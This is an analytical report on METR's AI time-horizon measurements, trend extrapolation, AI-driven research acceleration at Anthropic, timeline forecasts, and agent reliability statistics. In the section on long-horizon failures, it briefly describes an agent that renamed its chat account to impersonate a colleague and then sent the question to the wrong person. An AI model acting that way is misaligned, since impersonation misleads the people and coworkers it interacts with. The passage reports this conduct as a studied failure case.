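The length of METR's time horizon does not carry over to real work. Agents do worse when tasks are messy and when they are judged on the whole result, and OpenAI's agents have an implied 50% horizon of a little over two hours on work their users chose to give them. No single correction factor converts METR's horizon into one for real work, because the gap can be six-fold or 133-fold depending on the model and the conversion, and success varies widely between jobs within one company. Anyone deciding how long a task to delegate has to measure success on tasks of that kind, counting only the results they would accept.

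The growth rate transfers better to real work, though not completely. Kwa and colleagues found similar trends on messy and less messy tasks, and OpenAI's implied 50% horizon doubled in about five months. That is slower than METR's latest rate but faster than the original study's seven months. If both rates continued for a year, METR's horizon would grow about tenfold and OpenAI's about fivefold, so the ratio between them would roughly double.

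The data show much less sign of fast growth at 80% success. The OpenAI figures imply an increase from 13 to 16 minutes in seven months, which rounding error alone could explain, and Naam also finds slow growth. Impossible tasks and badly estimated task lengths may be lowering the 80% figures. But some of the failures on short tasks are surely real, and a user who needs an agent to be right four times out of five has so far gained less from the trend than one who can accept failure half the time.

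## How far can the trend be extrapolated?

Extrapolating an exponential trend takes two numbers, the current horizon and the doubling time. Suppose the leading agents have a 50% horizon of 16 hours, and we want to know when they will reach one working month, or 167 hours. The number of doublings needed is

log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4.

At METR's latest rate of 3.6 months per doubling, this takes about 12 months. At the original study's seven months, it takes about 24.

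Kwa and colleagues used a working month as the target in their forecast. An AI that could outdo most experts who had a month to work could write large applications and make scientific discoveries. New employees also take about a month to become useful, so an agent with that horizon might be able to learn about a company on the job.

The table shows how long it takes to reach 167 hours from different starting points.

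| Starting horizon | Wait at 3.6 months per doubling | Wait at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 16 months | 31 months |
| 16 hours | 12 months | 24 months |
| 32 hours | 9 months | 17 months |

An error in the growth rate affects a forecast more than an error in the starting horizon. Halving the starting horizon adds one doubling to the wait, while doubling the doubling time makes the whole wait twice as long. If the latest models already have a horizon of 40 hours, as Faisal's account of METR's November update suggests, a horizon of one working month is two doublings away. Models would reach it in July 2027 at the latest rate and in early 2028 at the older one.

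The growth rate matters more for distant targets. A horizon of 125 years, or about 250,000 working hours, is 13.9 doublings from 16 hours. Those doublings would take a little over four years at the latest rate and about eight at the older one.

### The shape of the curve

All these dates depend on the doubling time staying constant. The usual reason to expect this is that the inputs to AI, above all computing power (compute), have grown exponentially. If each doubling of the inputs lengthens the horizon by the same factor, the horizon grows exponentially too.

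Growth would level off if developers ran out of ways to increase those inputs. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on compute. While that share is small, a developer can raise it quickly by moving compute from other uses. Raising it from 1% of the budget to 50% increases spending on reinforcement learning 50-fold, but after that the spending can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

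There is also an argument that the time horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially if an AI is ever built that can do every task a person can do, however long. Such an AI's success rate would never drop to 50%, so its time horizon would be infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity.

The argument is valid, but we can't use it to predict when the curve will bend. It is also as much about the scale as about the AI, since a horizon can become infinite without any sudden jump in ability. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, for example, measures the AI against METR's contractors instead of a fixed success rate, so when the two are nearly equally reliable, the estimated horizon can take almost any value. If better-motivated people could do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, the same method gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 35.9 minutes.

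A more practical reason to expect faster growth is that very long tasks may not be much harder than long ones. Ajeya Cotra of METR points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that people can rarely split a one-hour debugging job among several workers but routinely split a month-long project. If most year-long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, an agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on a project of any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding all of it, and dividing six months of work cleanly might itself take two months. Still, going from 100-hour tasks to 1,000-hour tasks could be easier than going from one hour to ten.

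### Why past data barely separate the curves

A curve that will soon rise much faster than an exponential can still look almost exactly like one. Suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Six doublings then take 23.4 months, as they would at a constant 3.9 months each. Halfway through that period, the time horizons on the two curves differ by less than 40%, which is too little to detect when the estimate for a single model can easily be off by a factor of two.

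A year after the sixth doubling, the accelerating curve is about six times as high as the exponential. Its doubling times of 5, 4.5, 4.05 months and so on never add up to more than 50 months, however many there are. The time horizon on the accelerating curve therefore becomes infinite a little over two years after the sixth doubling, when the exponential has just reached its thirteenth doubling.

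*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found the same problem in the real data, where its four curves predicted held-out results about equally well. The table gives the average date at which each curve reaches each of two horizons, with 95% intervals.

| Growth of ability over time | Horizon of one month | Horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential horizon) | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
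| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic (accelerating) | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

These dates are later than the ones above partly because the data end in December 2025 and the fitted exponential doubles every 4.3 months. The gap between the curves matters more here than the dates themselves. The quadratic reaches the one-month horizon ten months earlier than the straight line does, and the 125-year horizon more than two and a half years earlier. The levelling curve never reaches either horizon.

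The power law can describe growth faster or slower than exponential, and fitting it gave no support for slower growth. But the curve that levels off fitted just as well, so this is weak evidence against a slowdown. Fitting a fifth curve, which reaches infinity on a particular date, was uninformative because the data hardly changed the date assumed beforehand.

A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019, and that an exponential or slightly faster curve would probably fit better with the older models included. The author then refitted the curves to all the models and again found that they fit about equally well. None of the four closely matched the bend in the trend around mid-2024. A forecaster therefore has to choose a curve based partly on a view of what causes the growth.

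### If compute growth slows

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue that the horizon grows in proportion to compute. Let C be the compute used to train a model, E the compute used for research experiments, and A the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result with half the training compute, A doubles. The horizon h depends on the product A × C, called effective compute.

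Both compute and the horizon grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. The researchers infer that h follows a power law,

h ∝ (A × C)^γ,

which means that

growth rate of h = γ × (growth rate of A + growth rate of C).

The next step is to explain where better algorithms come from. The researchers use a standard economic model of how ideas develop:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−b) × E^λ.

More experiments produce faster progress, and a positive b means that ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. Dividing by A gives a growth rate proportional to E^λ/A^b. This rate is steady only when the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which happens when A grows at λ/b times the rate of E. If training and experimental compute both grow at a rate g, then

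growth rate of h = γ × (1 + λ/b) × g.

With the paper's estimates of about 0.45 for γ and 0.95 for λ/b, each doubling of compute comes with nearly 0.9 doublings of the horizon. If compute grows half as fast, the horizon's doubling time doubles.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of different sizes trained with nearly the same algorithms, so differences within a family mostly reflect compute. One shared slope explained about 91% of the variation in log horizon within the groups they compared, and 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its compute. But the test covered only two families, most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the gains seemed to flatten for the largest models. The researchers don't consider the test decisive.

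They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own forecast of its spending, in which compute grows quickly until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under that forecast, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. The delay is longer for harder targets because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. For example, if growth halved today, a milestone one year away would be delayed by one year, and a milestone four years away by four.

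If extra compute also brings diminishing gains, as results from the largest models suggested, the forecast delays get longer, and a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two. Adding human researchers to the forecasting model changes little. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

The derivation assumes that experimental compute limits progress and that labour, human or AI, does not. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI researchers improve AI ever faster without extra hardware. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is contestable, and recent growth makes it harder to defend. In their model, the horizon can double twice as fast only if compute grows twice as fast. Horizons now double about every 3.6 months instead of seven, and METR has ruled out faster growth in training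 compute as the cause of a recent speed-up at Anthropic, though that finding doesn't cover compute for experiments, which the model also counts. The warning about 2028 could still be right, because compute may become the limit again once other sources of progress run out.

Developers could also slow the trend on purpose, and no curve fitted to past horizons accounts for such a decision. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry in September to slow down so that safety measures could catch up.

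### Faster progress at Anthropic

The best evidence that growth is speeding up comes from inside one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports a 1.9-fold acceleration in AECI, Anthropic's benchmark index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

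METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The estimate was 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

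Unreleased models also affect the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing steady growth with one jump when Claude Mythos appeared. Adding newer internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made the single-jump explanation much less plausible.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Other factors probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. AI still can't make major contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

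Outsiders will find this hard to check. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Enough benchmark scores are public to support a claim that progress sped up, but they don't show why, so the 80% figure rests almost entirely on METR's judgment. METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

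This report also doesn't justify halving the 3.6-month doubling time. METR's November trend includes models released during the faster period, so it already reflects at least some of the acceleration. And it covers several developers, while the twofold figure is for one.

### How much faster researchers must be

If overall progress has doubled, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out from the same split between compute and algorithms. (Cotra did not work on METR's assessment or see the redacted parts.)

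Suppose that training compute and better algorithms used to contribute equally to progress, one unit a year each, and that progress has since doubled to four units a year. If compute still contributes one unit, algorithms must contribute three, which is three times as much as before. If algorithms had originally contributed twice as much as compute, they would now have to contribute 2.5 times as much as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and how much of it is due to AI.

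Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so that

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experimental compute).

Without extra compute, doubling the speed of progress requires four times the labour, and tripling it requires nine times. The increase needed today is probably even larger, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra's rough guess is that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers ten times as productive, and Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve.

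The result depends heavily on the equal split. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI that gives labour about two thirds of the weight. With that weight, the calculation requires 2.8 to 5.2 times the labour instead of four to nine times. The match with employees' reports is also less reassuring than it looks, because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) noted that Anthropic employees surveyed in April had reported an average fourfold gain in coding. A METR study had found a gain of only 4% to 20%, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

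### The move to 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, forecasts when AI will reach a milestone called Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecast dates earlier, mostly because of METR's data. Daniel Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Eli Lifland cut it to 4.5. The table shows each forecaster's median date, by which they thought the milestone had an even chance of arriving.

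| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

By August the group no longer wanted to depend on time horizons alone. Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one after Claude Opus 4.6 came out. Forecasters also disagree about how sharply the curve will bend.

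Lifland and colleagues preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. In Kokotajlo's version, AI doubled programmers' speed in August 2026, the gain over their normal speed doubles every five months, and an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. A 20-fold speedup is easier to define as a target than a time horizon is, but the starting point depends on a guess about present productivity.

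After METR published its assessment of Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the assessment implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. All of the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. That means an AI so good that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers, which is a harder milestone than the one in the table. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

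The group tried several simple extrapolations, and most gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement gives the dates less support than it seems to, because the methods share much of their evidence. They draw on METR's estimate, Anthropic's record of how much research it has automated, and its employees' reports of their own productivity. If Anthropic is unusual, or if the redacted evidence is weaker than METR thought, several of the dates will be wrong.

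The group's full model gave an even earlier median of February 2027 once it kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's figure. That result needs particular caution because the model had given the figure less than a 4% chance. The remaining simulations may accurately describe an unlikely outcome, or the model may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong in the model and reached no firm conclusion.

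### Short timelines and self-sustaining acceleration

AI could soon automate AI research without setting off an explosion in capability. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, finds much stronger evidence that automation is near than that an explosion will follow. AI is already better at research, and improving faster, than Davidson had thought, so full automation must also be closer.

Better AI adds research labour, which helps produce better AI. This feedback sustains an acceleration only if each round of improvement makes the next one arrive sooner, even with no extra compute. In the earlier example, each doubling took 10% less time than the last, so the horizon reached infinity in a finite time. If ideas get harder to find faster than AI adds labour, each doubling might take 10% longer than the last, and progress would slow down even with AI doing all the research.

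Davidson finds the evidence strongest for the link from better AI to more labour, since a moderate rise in benchmark scores brought a large rise in useful work. The link from labour to total effort also looks stronger than before. Labour growth sped up at Anthropic while compute growth did not, yet progress roughly doubled. This rules out the strictest version of some economists' argument that progress can go only as fast as the scarcest input allows. But compute could become the limit later, and some new algorithms may work only at scales that require more of it.

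Davidson thinks either outcome is still possible, and is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project seems to be. Even without an explosion, automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast. On a logarithmic chart, a one-time speed-up like this gives a steeper straight line, while a self-sustaining one gives a curve that keeps getting steeper. One year of faster growth at Anthropic is not enough to distinguish between the two.

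### How earlier forecasts turned out

Recent forecasts of the time horizon have mostly underestimated its growth. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend, a doubling every seven months, to a one-month horizon in mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. At the latest rate, AI will reach that horizon about a year before the interval begins. The interval covered errors in the data but not a change in the trend, which the researchers named as one of their largest sources of uncertainty. They also said that if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued, the date could be as early as the start of 2027.

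Cotra's forecast for 2026 failed sooner. In January, Cotra expected the best 50% horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The long-run trend gave slightly under 20 hours, and Cotra raised this a little in case growth had sped up. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. By March, Cotra's guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, which may have been an overcorrection. If the horizon was around 40 hours in November, the latest growth rate would bring it to a little over 50 by the end of December, although the 40-hour figure comes from a different task suite.

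Experts also underestimated the acceleration at Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

Other forecasts were too fast. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues judged that events were moving at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027, and in August they put it at 70% to 90%. In November, the group found that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. These findings can all be right, because research speedup is only one of the many things the scenario predicted. The internal success rates that Naam compiled, for instance, are still far below its predictions.

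We can also check how well METR's growth rates would have predicted current horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes in February 2025. Over the next 21 months, doubling every seven months would have raised that to about eight hours. Doubling about every three months, as METR had found for 2024 models alone, would have raised it to about 126 hours. If the latest models are at 40 hours, the first forecast was five times too low, the second was three times too high, and the horizon doubled about every four months.

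The doubling times that METR published in 2026 give a similar range for the coming year. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, the horizon a year later would be about 145 hours with a doubling time of 196 days, 400 hours with one of 110 days, and nearly 700 hours with one of 89 days.

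## What does a longer time horizon say about reliability?

An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours fails about half of 12-hour tasks. People who delegate work usually want to know the longest tasks the agent gets right nearly every time. To work that out from the 50% horizon, they need a rule for how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. They could use the same rule to judge how far a good record on short tasks justifies trust on long ones.

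### A constant chance of failure

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest such rule. Suppose that a task is a chain of steps and that failing any step fails the whole task. Suppose also that the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next unit of task length given success so far, is the same from start to finish. The chance of success then decays like a radioactive substance:

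S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

Here t is the task's length in human time and h is the 50% horizon, which serves as the agent's half-life. An agent with a 12-hour horizon succeeds on 50% of 12-hour tasks, 25% of 24-hour tasks and 12.5% of 36-hour tasks. Doubling the length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work therefore has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work, because both days have to go right.

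To find the horizon at any success rate p, set 2^(−t/h) equal to p and take logarithms:

t = h × log₂(1/p).

For 80% success, log₂(1/0.8) is 0.32, so the 80% horizon is about h/3. The 99% horizon is about h/69 and the 99.9% horizon about h/693.

Ord found that this one-parameter curve fitted METR's 2025 results roughly as well as METR's two-parameter logistic curve, but did not run a formal statistical comparison. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rule turns a 50% horizon of 59 minutes into an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, close to METR's estimate of 15. The rule is much less accurate for Claude Opus 4.6, predicting an 80% horizon of nearly four hours when METR's estimate is about 70 minutes. METR's alternative curves at most double that estimate.

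People don't fit the rule either. METR's contractors succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard they would have completed about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, yet their success rate at that length was still above 20%. (Ord's paper gives the prediction as 6.25%, which is the figure for six hours.)

### A hazard that changes with length

Gus Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long machines and patients survive. It adds one parameter, k:

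S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Because of these estimates, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

For a given horizon, a lower k raises an agent's success rate on tasks longer than the horizon and lowers it on shorter ones. With a 12-hour horizon and a k of 0.6, an agent succeeds on 20% of 48-hour tasks, compared with 6% under a constant hazard. But it succeeds on only 86% of one-hour tasks, compared with 94% under a constant hazard.

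The data can't show that an agent becomes safer after the first hour of a job, because the fits use only whether it passed each task, not when it went wrong. They compare short tasks with different, longer tasks. Ord had already noted that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling hazard by itself. Suppose that an agent's half-life is one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the rest. It fails in 27% of attempts during the first hour and in 20% of the remaining attempts during the second. The failure rate falls because most of the remaining attempts are on the easier tasks, even though the hazard on each task stays constant.

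*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like the strength of a chess opponent, instead of modelling the task as a chain of steps. This explains the data about as well as the chain model does. METR's logistic curve can be written exactly as a Bradley–Terry model.

The two interpretations have different implications for how much it helps to check an agent's work. If a long task is a chain of ordinary steps, checking after each step should help a great deal. But if the task is long because it contains something hard, the agent may fail at that point however often somebody checks.

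### How long a task can an agent do 99% of the time?

The table applies four curves to the same 12-hour horizon. METR's two horizons for Opus 4.6 imply a logistic slope β of roughly 0.6.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic, β = 1 | Logistic, β = 0.6 | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 52 minutes | 3 hours | 1 hour 11 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes |
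| 99% | 10 minutes | 7 minutes | 20 seconds | 37 seconds |
| 99.9% | 1 minute | 43 seconds | 0.4 seconds | 0.8 seconds |

The 99% horizon could be ten minutes under a constant hazard or 20 seconds on the logistic curve with a β of 0.6, a thirtyfold range before allowing for any uncertainty in the 12-hour 50% horizon. If a company gave the agent a thousand five-minute jobs a day, all similar to METR's tasks, about five would fail under a constant hazard and about 48 on the logistic curve.

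Better data on hard tasks would not settle which curve is right. A Weibull curve with a k of 0.6 and a logistic curve with a β of 0.83 are equally steep at 12 hours, where METR's data are most informative about this agent's horizon. But the 99% horizon is 37 seconds on the Weibull curve and nearly three minutes on the logistic curve. In Hamilton's fits, according to Ord, the Weibull's 99% horizon was a twentieth of the logistic's. Hamilton found that the gap reached a hundredfold at still higher success rates.

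The overall fit also favours neither curve. The Weibull fitted better for seven models and the logistic for the other seven. METR also found that the two curves predicted held-out results about equally well. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible before considering the data, but he regards 99% horizons as "deeply uncertain".

Nguyen and Fithian found that reliability is roughly flat for tasks between two and 30 minutes long, which makes the extrapolation even less safe. An agent that is 99% reliable at two minutes may be nearly as reliable at 20, and a curve that falls steadily with the logarithm of task length cannot describe this well.

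Agents also occasionally fail trivial tasks. One of the curves METR tried caps predicted success at 99.5%, a limit suggested by research in which people failed trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time. With that cap, the 99% horizon for a β of 1 falls from seven minutes to under four, and there is no 99.9% horizon because predicted success stays below 99.9% for even the shortest tasks.

### Why METR reports no 99% horizon

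METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. TH1.1 has 228 tasks across all lengths. The number needed is so large because an agent that fails 1% of the time still has a 5% chance (0.99^300) of passing 300 different tasks without a failure. Even a perfect score on 300 tasks therefore only just rules out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence.

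Running the same tasks more often can't replace adding new ones, because the existing tasks may not include the kind the agent would fail. The scoring also has to be almost perfect. If 2% of tasks are broken, no agent can score above 98%, and METR would estimate every agent's 99% horizon at zero. Most of the tasks would have to be very short, which METR says makes them harder to design and harder to time people on. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the Weibull from the logistic at failure rates of around one in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

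METR expects the true 99% horizon to grow at about the same rate as the 50% and 80% horizons, since those two have grown at similar rates. That is plausible, but the 50% and 80% horizons come from the same fitted curve, so their agreement is weak evidence.

A company with one repetitive job is better placed than METR to measure an agent's reliability. It can run the agent on several thousand real cases and count the failures without guessing the shape of a curve, though the result will hold only for that job.

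### What a 50% success rate hides

A 50% success rate could mean that the agent has an even chance on every task, or that it always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the others. GPT-5 falls in between. METR found that on tasks near GPT-5's time horizon, it always passed about a third, always failed a third and had mixed results on the rest.

The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to retry a task. The table is based on the assumption that GPT-5 has exactly a 50% chance of success on each task in the mixed third.

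| | Every task a coin toss | Thirds, as with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds | 50% | 50% |
| At least one of four attempts succeeds | 94% | 65% |
| All four attempts succeed | 6% | 35% |
| Next attempt succeeds, after a success on the same task | 50% | 83% |
| Next attempt succeeds, after a failure on the same task | 50% | 17% |

If each attempt were a coin toss, a user who can recognise a good result would nearly always get one within four tries. Retries can't raise success above 67% with GPT-5's pattern of results, and most of the gain comes from the first retry or two. After that, it makes more sense to change the instructions or give the job to a person.

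Past success is more informative under GPT-5's pattern. An agent that has done a task once will probably succeed again on that task, or one very like it, provided that neither the agent nor its surroundings have changed. But success on a different two-hour task mostly shows that that task was in the easy third.

### How consistent are agents?

Researchers measure consistency by running an agent several times on each task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which used ten runs on each of 500 coding tasks, defines the two usual measures. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the share on which all k succeed. The gap between them is the share of tasks that the agent can do but doesn't do every time.

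The gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time is often large. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Li (2026) asked a working assistant that searches product documentation 739 questions, ten times each. The assistant found the right page in at least one run for 69.4% of questions and in all ten for 50.9%. It found the page in only some runs for about 18.5% of questions and never found it for about 31%. One common cause of the inconsistency was that the assistant started with a different number of parallel searches from run to run.

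*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reports that the gap between pass@3, the share of tasks an agent passes at least once in three runs, and pass^3, the share it passes all three times, often exceeds 20 percentage points. In one set of results on WebArena, which tests how well agents use websites, an agent succeeded in 69.5% of runs on average, with a pass@3 of 82.1% and a pass^3 of 53.8%. If every run had an independent 69.5% chance of success, those figures would have been 97% and 34%. The agent was far from consistent, but its failures were concentrated on particular tasks, as GPT-5's were.

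Older results show the same pattern. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) cite a test of customer-service tasks in *Beyond pass@1* in which GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time on one attempt and 25% of the time on all eight attempts. If the attempts had been independent, it would have succeeded on all eight only about 2% of the time. Multiplying success rates therefore makes an agent look much less dependable on a repeated job than it is, although one success doesn't show that it will always succeed.

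Inconsistency also makes it hard to tell whether an upgrade has helped. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues for a benchmark of 500 coding tasks. Detecting a gain of two percentage points takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark, and a gain of one point takes about 36.

The broadest study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), tested 15 models on two benchmarks and concluded that two years of large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. Its overall reliability score combines consistency, robustness to changes such as a reworded request, and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, which presents the findings, adds that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps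 because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Agents' average confidence had become more accurate, but they had not clearly improved at predicting which tasks they would fail.

This doesn't mean that newer agents fail as often as older ones. The researchers deliberately made their measures independent of accuracy. For consistency of outcomes, they score each task as

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the agent's success rate on that task, and then average over tasks. An agent that always fails a task scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. If a better model raises success on a task from 10% to 50%, its consistency falls from 0.64 to 0, although the user is plainly better off. As agents improve, many tasks pass through this middle range, which lowers the score for a while. The study is better evidence that users still can't predict which attempts will fail.

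Current models remain imperfect even on easy questions. In December 2026 Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, which measures the share of easy questions a model answers correctly every time it is asked. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports a best score of 92.4%, by another company's model. A single mistake in many repetitions is enough to lose a question, so fewer than 7.6% of the answers may have been wrong. Still, the score shows that models sometimes fail questions they are able to answer.

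### How errors build up on long tasks

Khanal and colleagues directly tested how performance changes with task length. They wrote 396 tasks in four bands, from under five minutes of human time to over two hours, and tested ten open models on them in 23,392 runs. They gave partial credit for completed subtasks because few agents finish the longest tasks. In software engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

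The time a task takes a person is not enough to predict whether an agent will fail at it. Merging five long files may take a person far longer than merging two short ones, while an agent needs only a few more commands. A success curve measured on software could badly mislead someone delegating paperwork, and using a curve measured on paperwork to delegate software work would be a worse mistake.

The study also counted "meltdowns", in which an agent's use of its tools becomes disorganised, often because it has lost track of what it was doing. They were most common among the strongest models, at up to 19% of runs, which the researchers attribute to those models' more ambitious plans. Giving agents a memory of earlier steps didn't help any of the ten models on long tasks and made some worse.

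On complicated jobs, small early differences can lead to very different results. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tested agents on business software such as accounting and customer-management programs. Scores varied most between repeated runs of the same job when it involved several programs, because each decision affected what the agent could do next. One agent failed at a ticketing program but continued with the rest of the job and earned 19 of 28 points, while most agents let that failure block everything after it. Other failures were not due to chance, such as one model's score of 0.10 on an expenses task in all three runs.

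*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed runs back to the earliest error that led to each failure. The median error came 18% of the way through the run, and errors typically showed only after another two thirds of the run. In one example, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

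If an agent has an even chance of finishing a task and is equally likely to go wrong at every point (a constant hazard), the median fatal error in failed runs comes about 42% of the way through. The observed errors came earlier, but this is weak evidence that the hazard falls during a task. The researchers looked for the earliest error, and a failed run can continue long after it, as in the example, which makes the error look earlier as a share of the run.

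Agents usually had the information they needed to notice the mistake. In 72% of the failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Some agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the problem came back in another form.

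These figures come from failed runs only, so they don't measure how often agents catch their mistakes and go on to succeed. A language model did the labelling, and nobody has checked a sample by hand. In the 88 runs where people had already marked the decisive mistake, the model's choice was within one step of theirs 59% of the time. Most of the runs were also fairly short, with a median of nine steps in one system and 33 in another.

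Catching errors early could greatly improve reliability. If an agent with a 12-hour horizon does a 12-hour task in 12 one-hour steps, then under a constant hazard each step succeeds 94.4% of the time and all 12 succeed half the time, so dividing the task doesn't improve reliability by itself. But if someone checks each step and the agent can repeat it once, the chance of failing a step twice is 0.056², or 0.3%, and the whole task succeeds 96% of the time.

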